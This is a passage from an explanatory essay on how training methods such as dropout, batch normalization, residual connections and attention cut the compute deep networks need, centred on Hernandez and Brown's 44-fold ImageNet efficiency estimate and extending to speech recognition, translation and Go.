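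Dropout can also be seen as a way to average many networks without training each one separately. Averaging separately trained networks reduces errors but multiplies the computation needed for training. AlexNet applied dropout to two layers of 4,096 units, which allowed 2^8192 combinations of active units. Each combination is a smaller network, and all of them share one set of weights. Using every unit at half strength approximates the average of these networks.

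In AlexNet, dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. Karpathy's experiment gives some idea of the gain in accuracy. Dropout and ReLU together, with somewhat longer training, removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, and he credited dropout with most of the improvement.

Dropout thus helps when data is scarce but requires more compute. Its compute-equivalent gain depends on how many examples are available. When a large network has seen each image many times, further training without dropout may only make it memorize those images better, so the gain from dropout can be very large or even undefined. When new examples are plentiful, overfitting is slight and dropout mainly slows learning. If it still doubled the number of training steps, its gain would be about one half, which is a loss.

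This is why developers of large language models often omit dropout. Such a model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, whereas AlexNet trained on each photograph about 90 times. The model has little opportunity to memorize passages instead of learning general patterns, so its developers usually do better to use the compute for a larger model or more text. Dropout becomes more useful if they have little text and must repeat it many times.

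### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the inputs to each unit during training. These inputs shift as earlier layers learn, and a small change near the start of the network can grow as it passes through and push later units into flat or extreme regions of their activation functions. Researchers used to avoid this with small learning rates and careful starting weights.

Networks usually learn from a small batch of examples at a time. For each unit, the program takes its summed input x for every example in the batch and computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of these values. It then calculates

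x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ·x̂ + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters, so it can give the values a different scale or average, or undo the normalization, where that helps. After training, the program replaces μ and σ² with fixed values estimated from the training data, so the output for one image no longer depends on the other images in the batch.

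Suppose a unit receives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the four examples in a batch. The mean and variance are both 5, so batch normalization changes these values to about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If training doubles all the weights leading into the unit, it receives 4, 8, 12 and 16. The normalized values stay the same, so the size of the weights no longer affects the unit's output. Ioffe and Szegedy also show that larger weights receive smaller gradients, which limits the weights' growth.

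They tested the method on Inception, which had 13.6 million parameters, and counted the training steps needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a single guess:

| Network | Steps to 72.2% (millions) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 | 72.7% |
| With other changes and 5 times the learning rate | 2.1 | 73.0% |
| With other changes and 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 | 74.8% |
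| As in the third row, but with sigmoids | never | 69.8% |

The well-known 14-fold reduction in training steps comes from the third row. Batch normalization alone reduced the steps 2.3-fold. To reach 14-fold, Ioffe and Szegedy also raised the learning rate, lowered it faster during training, removed dropout and local response normalization, weakened a penalty on large weights, distorted the images less and shuffled them more thoroughly. The shuffling by itself improved accuracy by about one percentage point.

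Batch normalization does account for some of this additional gain. Raising the original Inception's learning rate fivefold made its parameters grow until the computer could no longer represent them, but the same rate was safe with batch normalization. However, the paper reports no run of the original network with better shuffling or without dropout, so part of the 14-fold gain might have been possible without batch normalization. The 14-fold figure measures the combined effect of several changes that batch normalization made possible or at least convenient.

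Hernandez and Brown describe the gain from batch normalization as a 14-fold reduction in floating-point operations, but the original experiment counted training steps. The two reductions are close if a step takes about the same compute with and without normalization, although normalization adds some arithmetic. Hernandez and Brown credit batch normalization with a meaningful part of the 44-fold fall in the compute needed for AlexNet-level accuracy.

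Batch normalization also raised the best accuracy from 72.2% to 74.8%. The original network never reached 74.8%, so the compute-equivalent gain at that accuracy is unknown. A larger Inception without batch normalization might have reached it, so the result doesn't show that batch normalization lowers the minimum achievable error across network sizes. At this fixed size, though, the original network had stopped improving with longer training, while the normalized one continued to improve.

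Researchers disagree about why batch normalization works. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed its success to reducing what they called internal covariate shift, the continual change in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training. As evidence, they trained a small digit classifier with and without batch normalization and plotted the inputs to a typical unit in its last hidden layer. The inputs drifted much less with batch normalization, and the normalized network was more accurate. The experiment shows that stable inputs and better learning occurred together, but not that the stability caused the improvement.

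A rival explanation is that rescaling makes large training steps safe, whether or not the distributions stay fixed. The Inception results fit this well, since much of the speedup appeared only after the learning rate was increased. The random makeup of each batch also adds noise to training, which can reduce overfitting much as dropout does. Ioffe and Szegedy discussed both effects and left the precise influence on gradients to further study. Knowing which explanation is right matters much more for predicting whether another technique could replace batch normalization than for measuring the gain.

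Replacements for batch normalization are of practical interest because the method depends on the batch. If a batch contains one example and a unit receives one value, that value equals the mean, so the normalized input is always zero. Batch normalization would therefore not have worked in the fully connected layers of Cireşan's and Karpathy's digit networks, which learned from one image at a time. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) also treats internal covariate shift as the problem, but proposes a way to normalize hidden layers without batch statistics.

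Careful starting weights may also be able to replace batch normalization. Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier, and could not get the network to learn in a few attempts. They suspected that it needed careful initialization to learn without batch normalization, and cited 2019 research on how to do this.

The inventions overlap in other ways too. With batch normalization, the sigmoid version of Inception reached 69.8% accuracy instead of staying at chance, so the network needed either ReLUs or batch normalization to learn, but not both. Batch normalization also let Ioffe and Szegedy remove dropout without increasing overfitting. An ablation that removes only one technique can therefore make it look unimportant, even if removing two together would stop the network from learning.

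### Residual connections

By 2015, better initialization and batch normalization had made it possible to start training networks with tens of layers, but adding still more layers made the networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet. The deeper one used twice as much arithmetic per image but had a slightly higher error, 28.54% versus 27.94%. Its error was also higher on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

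This is surprising because the deeper network should be able to do everything the shallower one can. Copying the 18 trained layers and setting the extra ones to pass their input through unchanged would give exactly the same error as the shallower network. A solution at least that good therefore existed, but training did not find it.

A residual connection makes it easy for a layer to do nothing. It carries the input x around a small group of layers, usually two or three, and adds it to their output:

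y = F(x) + x

Here F is the function that the group computes. If the best thing to do is leave x unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero. In a plain network, the group would have to learn to reproduce x through several non-linear layers. When a change is useful, the group learns only the difference between the desired output and the input, which is called the residual. The addition requires no extra parameters and almost no compute, so He and colleagues could compare networks of the same depth, width and cost:

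| Layers | Multiply-add operations per image (billions) | Error, plain | Error, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 3.6 | 28.54% | 25.03% |
| 50 | 3.8 | not reported | 22.85% |
| 101 | 7.6 | not reported | 21.75% |
| 152 | 11.3 | not reported | 21.43% |

At 18 layers, the two designs were almost equally accurate, though the residual network learned faster early on. At 34 layers, the residual design was 3.5 points better. The networks with 50 or more layers used a three-layer group that needed less compute and a slightly different shortcut, so the differences in the lower rows are not due to depth alone, but the pattern is still clear enough. A test on the 18-layer network alone would have suggested that residual connections hardly affected final accuracy.

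He and colleagues also tried to solve the problem with more compute, but the deeper plain network still did worse after three times as many training iterations. It needed twice the arithmetic per image, so this run used about six times the compute of the normal 18-layer run. On CIFAR-10, plain networks became harder to train as they grew from 20 to 56 layers, and one with 110 layers had an error above 60%. With residual connections, the error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110.

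Residual connections are the clearest case here of a method change that was needed before more compute helped. ReLU made a network learn faster, but the tanh version also improved with longer training. Using more compute to add depth made plain networks worse, but it improved networks with residual connections. Within the range that He and colleagues tested, a plain network could not match a deeper residual one by adding layers, so the compute-equivalent gain measured this way has no finite value.

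Adding depth is only one way to use more compute. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" also reports results for PReLU-net, an earlier design without residual connections. Its error of 24.27% was lower than that of the first 34-layer residual network. Plain networks could still improve through other changes, including wider layers. The 34-layer result shows that adding layers to a plain network stopped helping, but finding the limit of all plain networks would require varying width, depth and training time together.

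It is also uncertain why plain depth fails. He and colleagues conjectured that very deep plain networks learn exponentially slowly. In that case enough training would eventually work, but each additional layer could multiply the time required, and tripling the iterations would be far too little. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause in their networks, because they used batch normalization throughout and checked that the gradients in the plain networks had healthy sizes. Vanishing gradients would have explained why the shortcut helps, since the slope of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1, which stays close to 1 even when F′(x) is close to zero.

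Residual connections may also reduce the problem without removing it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) compares simplified plain and residual networks after the same number of passes through the data. Going from 32 to 44 layers raised the training loss from 0.13 to 0.46 (3.5-fold) in the plain networks and from 0.055 to 0.083 (1.5-fold) in the residual ones. The deepest plain network needed a learning rate ten times lower than the others, which may partly explain its slow progress.

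In extremely deep networks, the shortage of data became a problem again. Kaiming He and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,202 layers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, to a training error below 0.1%. Its error on new images was 7.93%, worse than the 6.43% of their 110-layer network. They attributed this to overfitting, since the larger network had 19.4 million parameters, and suggested that stronger measures against overfitting, such as dropout, might help.

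## How much less compute does AlexNet-level accuracy need than in 2012?

The inventions overlap, so adding up their separate gains doesn't give the total. Hernandez and Brown measured the total directly, as a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet.

### How they measured it

Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet from public code. The correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the test photographs, and they used this top-5 accuracy as the target. They then trained 14 later networks, mostly from public code with its recommended settings, and recorded how many passes through the training set each one needed to match AlexNet. For a 15th, EfficientNet, they used figures supplied by its designers.

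The compute for each network is

training compute = 3 × operations per image × images per pass × passes

The factor of 3 is there because backpropagation takes about twice as many operations as running the network on an image, and training does both. Each pass covers 1.28 million photographs. AlexNet used 0.77 billion operations per image and made 90 passes:

3 × 0.77 billion × 1.28 million × 90 ≈ 2.7 × 10^17

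EfficientNet-b0, the smallest version of EfficientNet, used 0.39 billion operations per image and reached the target in four passes:

3 × 0.39 billion × 1.28 million × 4 ≈ 6.0 × 10^15

Reaching AlexNet-level accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The compute needed halved about five and a half times in those seven years, and Hernandez and Brown put the halving time at 16 months.

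Some sources give AlexNet about twice as many operations as Hernandez and Brown do. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) lists 1.42 billion per image, probably because it counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, while Hernandez and Brown count them as one. This difference in counting doesn't affect the ratio. All the networks trained on the same photographs, so the 44-fold reduction includes no benefit from larger or better datasets.

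### Why hardware is a separate factor

The 44-fold reduction counts operations, so it excludes the 11-fold gain from Moore's law over the same seven years. A faster chip performs the same operations in less time. Someone training EfficientNet in 2019 benefited from both gains. Training took 44 times fewer operations, and if hardware followed Moore's law, each operation cost about 11 times less, so the total cost was about 480 times lower.

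Hernandez and Brown also multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute for the largest training runs by the 25-fold efficiency gain the best network had reached by 2018, which gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They call this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. It applies an efficiency gain measured on one image task to the largest systems of the time, which included game-playing programs and language models.

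### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes or by using fewer operations in each pass. Hernandez and Brown separated the two for every network that held the record for a time:

| Network | Date | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
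| MobileNet | April 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet, the first version of the Inception design, used 2.6 times as many operations per image as AlexNet, but it needed only 8 passes through the training data to match AlexNet's accuracy, compared with AlexNet's 90. ShuffleNet needed 24 passes, but each took much less compute. EfficientNet used slightly less compute per pass than AlexNet, and most of its savings came from needing only 4 passes.

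No network improved on GoogLeNet's record for two and a half years, although researchers published several networks with higher accuracy in that time. VGG-11, a plain 11-layer network, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 1.4 times as much compute to match it. ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, needed 2.2 times less compute than AlexNet but almost twice as much as GoogLeNet.

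Residual connections look much less important here than in the experiments by Kaiming He's group, because AlexNet's accuracy is too low a target to require 50 layers. When Hernandez and Brown reduced ResNet-50's depth, width and image resolution, it reached the target with 2.1 times less compute.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold gain to five causes. The first two are batch normalization and residual connections. The third is sparsity, which means omitting many of the connections between feature detectors to save operations. GoogLeNet's designers named sparsity as their main inspiration, so Hernandez and Brown credit it with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. Dividing ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain by 4.3 leaves a factor of 5.8 for normalization and residual connections. The fourth cause is choosing the right network size for the target, as with the smaller ResNet-50. The fifth is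 architecture search, in which a program tries many designs. Hernandez and Brown link it to EfficientNet's 1.8-fold advantage over ShuffleNet v2.

This division is tentative. Hernandez and Brown ran only a few ablations and relied partly on what designers said about their own networks, and designers have a reason to emphasize what is new. The calculation for sparsity assumes that nothing else contributed to GoogLeNet's gain and that the gains multiply.

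The 44-fold reduction covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used to search for EfficientNet's design. It also leaves out the compute researchers save on failed runs because some inventions make training succeed with a wider range of settings.

### How reliable is the 44?

The 44-fold gain depends heavily on when AlexNet's training stopped. After 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, AlexNet had already reached 78.8% accuracy, 0.3 points below its final level. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. Accuracy rises very slowly near the end of training, so a tiny change in the target accuracy can change the compute needed by a third.

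EfficientNet's figure is sensitive to the number of training passes too, because it is based on only four. The gain would have been about 59-fold with three passes and about 35-fold with five. For this measurement, EfficientNet's designers also shortened the warm-up, an initial period with small learning rates, from five passes to one.

The learning rate mattered for the other networks as well. Under the usual schedule, it stays constant for 30 passes and then drops to a tenth of its value. Many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in the 31st pass, just after the drop. Hernandez and Brown replaced this schedule with a smooth decline, which often increased the measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed the final accuracy. They kept AlexNet on its original schedule and report no run of it on the smooth one. Some of the gain they measured for the newer networks may therefore come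 from the schedule, which might have helped AlexNet too.

Other choices in the measurement probably make the 44-fold estimate too low. The public copy of AlexNet seems to have had better starting weights than the original, so the original may have needed more compute. Researchers had also tuned the newer networks for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly. The estimate also leaves out savings from less precise arithmetic, which later chips can perform faster.

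The retrained AlexNet was also less accurate than the original, with an error rate of 20.9% compared with 18.2% for a single network in the 2012 contest. Part of the difference may come from the test, because Hernandez and Brown showed the networks only the central part of each photograph, which not all the original papers did. Given these uncertainties, it is safer to say that the compute needed fell by a factor of a few tens than by exactly 44.

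As a check, they repeated the comparison at ResNet-50's accuracy of 92.9%. EfficientNet-b1, a slightly larger version, needed a tenth of ResNet-50's compute four years later. They give a halving time of 17 months and were surprised that it was so close to the 16 months for AlexNet.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. A tenfold reduction in four years means compute halved about every 14 months, rather than every 17. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of records that began with this study's results, gives the compute of the two networks as 17 and 0.75 in the same unit, a 23-fold reduction, although it also lists the reduction as tenfold. If the 23-fold figure is right, compute halved about every 11 months, and progress was noticeably faster at the higher target.

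### Why a harder target makes old methods look worse

Several causes could produce such a difference, but theory gives a reason to expect one. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated the halving time for five targets. They used top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's best guess:

| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
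| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

These figures come from a statistical model fitted to published results, not from retraining networks. The halving time changes little up to 80% and then falls steeply.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method has an error of 20% + 20% × C^(−0.25), and a new method has an error of 10% + 20% × C^(−0.25). The two curves are identical except that the new method has a lower floor.

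| Target error | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16 | 1 | 16-fold |
| 25% | 256 | 3.2 | 81-fold |
| 22% | 10,000 | 7.7 | 1,296-fold |
| 20% | out of reach | 16 | undefined |

The new method's efficiency gain grows without limit as the target error approaches the lowest error the old method can reach. If the new method arrived seven years after the old one, the compute needed would halve every 21 months for a target error of 30% but every 8 months for 22%, even though the two methods are the same in both cases.

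The collapse at 88% probably has a similar cause. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the amount of training data limits accuracy. Their central estimates imply that a network using 2012 methods and only ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs could not exceed about 86% with any amount of compute. A target of 88% is above that limit, so 0.67 months is not a meaningful measure of the usual pace of invention. They also warn that the model may be unreliable outside the range of their data.

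Even the longest halving time in the table is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. The choice of target doesn't explain the gap, because AlexNet's top-1 accuracy, measured on one crop of each photograph, is 56.5%, close to the easiest target in the table.

Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that retraining old networks with modern software gives those networks an unfair advantage. But Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and faster software doesn't reduce the number of operations in a network. The estimates may differ only because they are uncertain. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the statistical study, points out that its overall estimate of nine months has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months, which includes 16 months.

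### Measurements since 2019

Nobody appears to have extended the AlexNet-level series with comparable operation counts. EfficientNet, from May 2019, is the latest image-recognition entry in OpenAI's list, which OpenAI last changed in June 2020. Later measurements use a higher accuracy target, a different unit or easier photographs.

*Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) describes DAWNBench, a Stanford University contest to train a network to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet as quickly or as cheaply as possible. That target is close to ResNet-50's level. In Stanford DAWN's published results, one of the organizers' own entries from October 2017 took 13 days and cost $2,323. By March 2020, a team at Alibaba needed 22 minutes and $7.43. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 313.

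This saving came from better methods, faster chips, lower prices and software that kept the chips busier. The equipment mattered even when the network's design stayed the same. In the same month, the organizers trained another network of the same design on different graphics cards with different software for only $1,113. The cost of Google's ResNet-50 entries, which ran on its own chips, fell from $82 in March 2018 to $12.60 in September.

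Stanford DAWN's *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench* announced the end of the contest in March 2020 in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, the best MLPerf training time on ImageNet fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020. But contestants also used more and more chips. Dividing the same work among them shortens training without reducing the number of operations, so these times can't replace Hernandez and Brown's measure.

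In *ffcv ImageNet Training*, Leclerc, Ilyas and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 to 93.2% top-5 accuracy in 40 passes. The images were 160 pixels wide for most of the training and 192 for the last quarter, instead of the usual 224. The work in a convolutional network is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so this run needed about a quarter of the operations in a standard 90-pass run. The comparison slightly favours the new procedure, because the group also averaged the network's predictions over each test photograph and its mirror image, which raises accuracy without extra training.

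Their smallest run came closest to AlexNet's accuracy. It trained an 18-layer residual network to 86.8% top-5 accuracy in 16 passes, using about 5.9 × 10^16 operations if the images were the same sizes. Hernandez and Brown's version of this network used 9.8 × 10^16 operations to reach only 79.1%. Better training had made an old design considerably more efficient, but the run still used about ten times as many operations as EfficientNet needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

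MosaicML's *Mosaic ResNet Deep Dive* reports a larger saving in training time. On the same eight graphics processors, the company trained a nearly unchanged ResNet-50 to 76.6% top-1 accuracy in 25 minutes, compared with 180 minutes for its baseline. These are the company's own figures. Part of the 7.1-fold speedup came from loading images faster, so the number of operations probably fell by less.

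The recent study closest in method uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Jordan's *cifar10-airbench* reports 96% accuracy with 3.1 × 10^15 operations, compared with 32.3 × 10^15 for standard training of an 18-layer residual network. That is a tenfold saving in operations and about a 15-fold saving in training time. Efficiency evidently kept improving after 2019, at least on that task, but the CIFAR-10 saving can't simply be treated as a continuation of the ImageNet series.

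### AlexNet's own advance

The 44-fold reduction in compute is measured from AlexNet, which already used ReLUs and dropout, so it excludes the gains from both. The sixfold speedup that AlexNet's designers measured for ReLUs is additional.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Hernandez and Brown measured the decline in the compute needed to reach one level in that range, an error rate of 20.9%. Their figure leaves out the inventions that first brought networks to that level, and most of the value of those that reduced error further.

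Hernandez and Brown acknowledge this and think the missing part is probably larger than the part they measured. They suggest that reaching a new capability for the first time might improve efficiency 100-fold or more. In its summary of the study, OpenAI argues that such breakthroughs may have reduced the required resources "from totally infeasible to merely high". The 100-fold figure is a judgement, because nobody has scaled up the systems before AlexNet far enough to measure it. Such figures become less meaningful as the comparison goes further back, since almost any working method is astronomically more efficient than trying every possible solution. Hernandez and Brown therefore recommend comparing whole scaling curves in such cases.

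The 44-fold reduction is more useful for estimating what later methods could have done with less compute. At the pace of Moore's law, hardware takes about 11 years to improve 44-fold. With EfficientNet, the same spending on hardware from around 2001 might have been enough to match AlexNet's 79.1% accuracy, if the photographs had been available and the older chips could have run the network efficiently. Beating the hand-designed runner-up would have taken even less compute, because its accuracy was only 73.8%. But this calculation assumes methods invented between 2012 and 2019, so it doesn't show how much compute a network from the 1990s would have needed to reach 79.1%, or whether it could have reached it.

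## What carried neural networks past older systems in speech, translation and Go?

Neural networks overtook older systems in speech recognition between 2009 and 2012, in translation between 2014 and 2016, and in Go by 2016. In all three cases, compute increased greatly, but the methods also changed.

### Speech recognition

Around 2010, most speech recognizers still combined two statistical models. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats speech as a sequence of states, such as the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound, and handles differences in speaking speed. A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) scores how well a short stretch of sound fits each state. Both models learned from recordings, but engineers designed their inputs. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes "highly engineered preprocessing" that discarded most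 of the sound wave and kept what seemed useful for telling speech sounds apart.

Around 1990, researchers tried replacing the Gaussian mixture model (GMM) with a neural network that had one hidden layer. The improvement was too small to displace GMMs, and engineers mostly used the networks to supply extra inputs to the older system. Hinton and colleagues blame the hardware and learning algorithms of the time, which were inadequate for training many hidden layers on large amounts of data. Some early networks that ran on special-purpose chips did compete with the best systems. They included recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that recurrent networks then fell out of favour because they were hard to train.

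*Deep Learning for AI* reports that neural networks began to overtake older speech recognition systems in 2009, when two graduate students using graphics processors slightly outperformed the best system on TIMIT, a small standard set of recordings. In 2010, essentially the same network won on large-vocabulary speech, and by 2012 Google was using a version in Android voice search. In Hinton and colleagues' review of five large-vocabulary tasks, deep networks did well against highly tuned GMM systems on all five and beat the best earlier results by a large margin on some.

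The 2009 network had up to eight hidden layers with a few thousand units each. Deng and colleagues give three main reasons why such networks succeeded: more layers, sensible starting weights combined with much faster hardware, and a larger number of context-dependent outputs. The outputs depend on context because a speech sound changes with its neighbours. The t in "tea", for example, differs from the t in "tree". Each sound therefore has separate states for different neighbours, and the network learned to predict thousands of these states instead of a few dozen plain sounds.

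Neural speech recognizers kept much of the old system, including the HMM and most of the software that searched for the most likely sentence. A GMM system even prepared their training data by marking which HMM state each moment of a recording belonged to.

The winning networks also used unsupervised pre-training. Deng and colleagues recall that training was at first so slow, even on graphics processors, that nobody could run enough experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. Later experiments showed that pre-training is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech. In that case, it mainly gives the starting weights roughly the right scale, which researchers can also do by choosing random weights of the right size.

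Deng and colleagues attribute the success largely to backpropagation in "rather standard" networks, which suggests that much of it came from depth and from hardware that made deep networks practical to train. But better starting weights and context-dependent outputs were changes in method, and the context-dependent outputs greatly improved the results. The overview does not measure how much each contributed.

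Some old ideas worked better once researchers applied them differently. Early speech networks applied convolution across time, but the hidden Markov model already handled that variation. Convolution worked much better when researchers later applied it across neighbouring frequencies, where it helps with differences between speakers' vocal tracts. The networks also did better on less processed sound than on the inputs engineers had designed for Gaussian mixture models.

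Hinton and colleagues argue that GMMs describe some patterns very inefficiently. A suitable model needs only a few parameters to describe points near the surface of a sphere, but a GMM has to cover the surface with a large number of separate clusters. Hinton and colleagues think speech has a similar structure, because a small number of movements in the vocal tract produce it. This is a reason to expect GMMs to gain less from added compute, though it is an argument rather than a measured scaling curve.

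### The bottleneck in translation

The older translation programs were phrase-based. They stored translations of short phrases, learned from texts in two languages, and combined them using several separately tuned components. One component, trained on text in the target language alone, scored how fluent the output was.

The neural alternative used one recurrent network, the encoder, to read the sentence and another, the decoder, to write the translation. The encoder compressed the whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, and the decoder received only that vector. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, used 8,000 numbers, or 1,600 per word for a five-word sentence and 160 per word for a fifty-word one. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that such networks worked well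 on sentences of up to about 20 words but had difficulty with longer ones. It proposed cutting long sentences into clauses and translating each one separately.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed the bottleneck with a mechanism they called attention. Their encoder keeps one vector h_j for each source word j, describing the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder writes word i of the translation, a small network scores how relevant each source word is, given the decoder's current state s_(i−1):

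e_ij = a(s_(i−1), h_j)

The program converts these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the source vectors:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

c_i = Σ_j α_ij·h_j

If three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the weighted average of their vectors, c_i, mostly reflects the first word. The decoder gets a new average for every word it writes, and a longer source sentence gives it more vectors to average. Backpropagation trains the scoring network together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which words correspond. The model must compute one weight for every pair of source and target words, or 900 for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation.

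Bahdanau and colleagues compared networks with and without attention on English-to-French translation. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words and short phrases in a translation match those in a human translation. Each network's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most frequent words in each language.

| System | Longest training sentence (words) | Training time (hours) | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
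|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 30 | 109 | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| With attention | 30 | 113 | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| Without attention | 50 | 108 | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| With attention | 50 | 111 | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| With attention, trained longer | 50 | 252 | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Phrase-based system (Moses) | – | – | 33.30 | 35.63 |

The two networks in each pair trained on the same kind of graphics processor for almost the same time, so the comparison is at roughly equal compute. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention added about nine points, while training the network with attention 2.3 times as long added only 1.7.

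The scores by sentence length show that the gain came from longer sentences. Without attention, quality dropped sharply as sentences got longer. The network with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. In one long test sentence, the network without attention started well but turned "based on his status as a health care worker" into the French for "based on his state of health", while the network with attention translated the phrase correctly.

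### When translation crossed over

Sutskever and colleagues got past the bottleneck without attention, using long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, a recurrent design from 1997 that preserves signals over many steps. They also fed in each source sentence backwards, which put its first words next to the first words of the translation and made the connection between them easier to learn. Reversing the sentences raised the BLEU score from 25.9 to 30.6 with no extra compute, and their networks had little trouble with long sentences.

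They used much more hardware than Bahdanau and colleagues, about ten days on eight graphics processors. Four of the eight only calculated the probabilities of the 80,000 possible output words. A shortage of compute was thus part of the reason for the limited vocabulary, which made the translations worse. In the table above, the attention network beats the phrase-based system once sentences with unknown words are left out. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (2014) also found that the phrase-based system's lead shrank considerably on sentences without unknown words.

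The date of the crossover depends on which systems count. These are scores on the same English-to-French test, several of them collected by Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*:

| System | Year | Attention | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase-based system | 2014 | – | 33.3 |
| Best phrase-based system | 2014 | – | 37.0 |
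| One LSTM system | 2014 | no | 30.6 |
| Five LSTM systems combined | 2014 | no | 34.8 |
| Eight LSTM systems combined | 2015 | no | 35.6 |
| Combined LSTM systems, with unknown words filled in | 2015 | no | 37.5 |
| One 16-layer system | 2016 | no | 36.3 |
| One 16-layer system | 2016 | yes | 37.7 |

Neural translation passed an ordinary phrase-based system in 2014 and the best one in 2015, both times without attention. The 2015 result needed several networks and a separate step that looked up translations for unknown words. A single network first beat the best phrase-based system in 2016, with attention. On English-to-German, however, Zhou and colleagues only roughly matched the phrase-based system, scoring 20.6 against 20.7. They consider German harder because it is less like English, but they also had only 4.5 million sentence pairs for it, compared with 36 million for French.

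Their experiments also show that the value of attention depends heavily on the rest of the system. Attention added nine points in the small networks of 2014 but only 1.4 in the 16-layer ones. The deep network without attention still fell behind on long sentences, so the bottleneck remained, but greater depth had made it much less harmful.

To train a network that deep, Zhou and colleagues had to add fast-forward connections, which carry information between layers without passing through a non-linearity, much as residual connections do. Without them, a network with two encoder layers and two decoder layers scored 33.3, and training deeper ones kept failing because the parameters grew out of control. Doubling the small network's width raised its score to only 33.8, whereas adding the new connections at the original width raised it to 34.7. They had plenty of compute, with 16 to 32 graphics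 processors running for ten days, but they needed the new design to make use of it.

After the crossover, costs fell quickly. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the Transformer of 2017 needed 61 times less compute than the system by Sutskever and colleagues to reach the same quality. They put the older system's training at 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP and the smaller Transformer's at 3.3 × 10^18. The Transformer reached the older system's level about 20% of the way through training:

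4.0 × 10^19 / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10^18) ≈ 61

That corresponds to a halving time of six months. Moore's law would have made hardware only about 2.8 times better in those three years. A similar calculation gives a 9-fold reduction in one year relative to GNMT, Google's 2016 neural system. Both figures reflect every difference between the systems. Each applies to only one level of quality, so neither shows whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

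### Go

Before AlphaGo, the strongest Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search. They built a tree of possible continuations and judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from it to the end. Go has so many legal moves that this approach had reached only amateur level.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added neural networks to the search. A policy network suggested which moves to examine, and a value network estimated who was winning without playing the game out. The resulting program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

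Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule by which a later program, KataGo, combines the two networks. At each position, the search follows the move c with the highest score:

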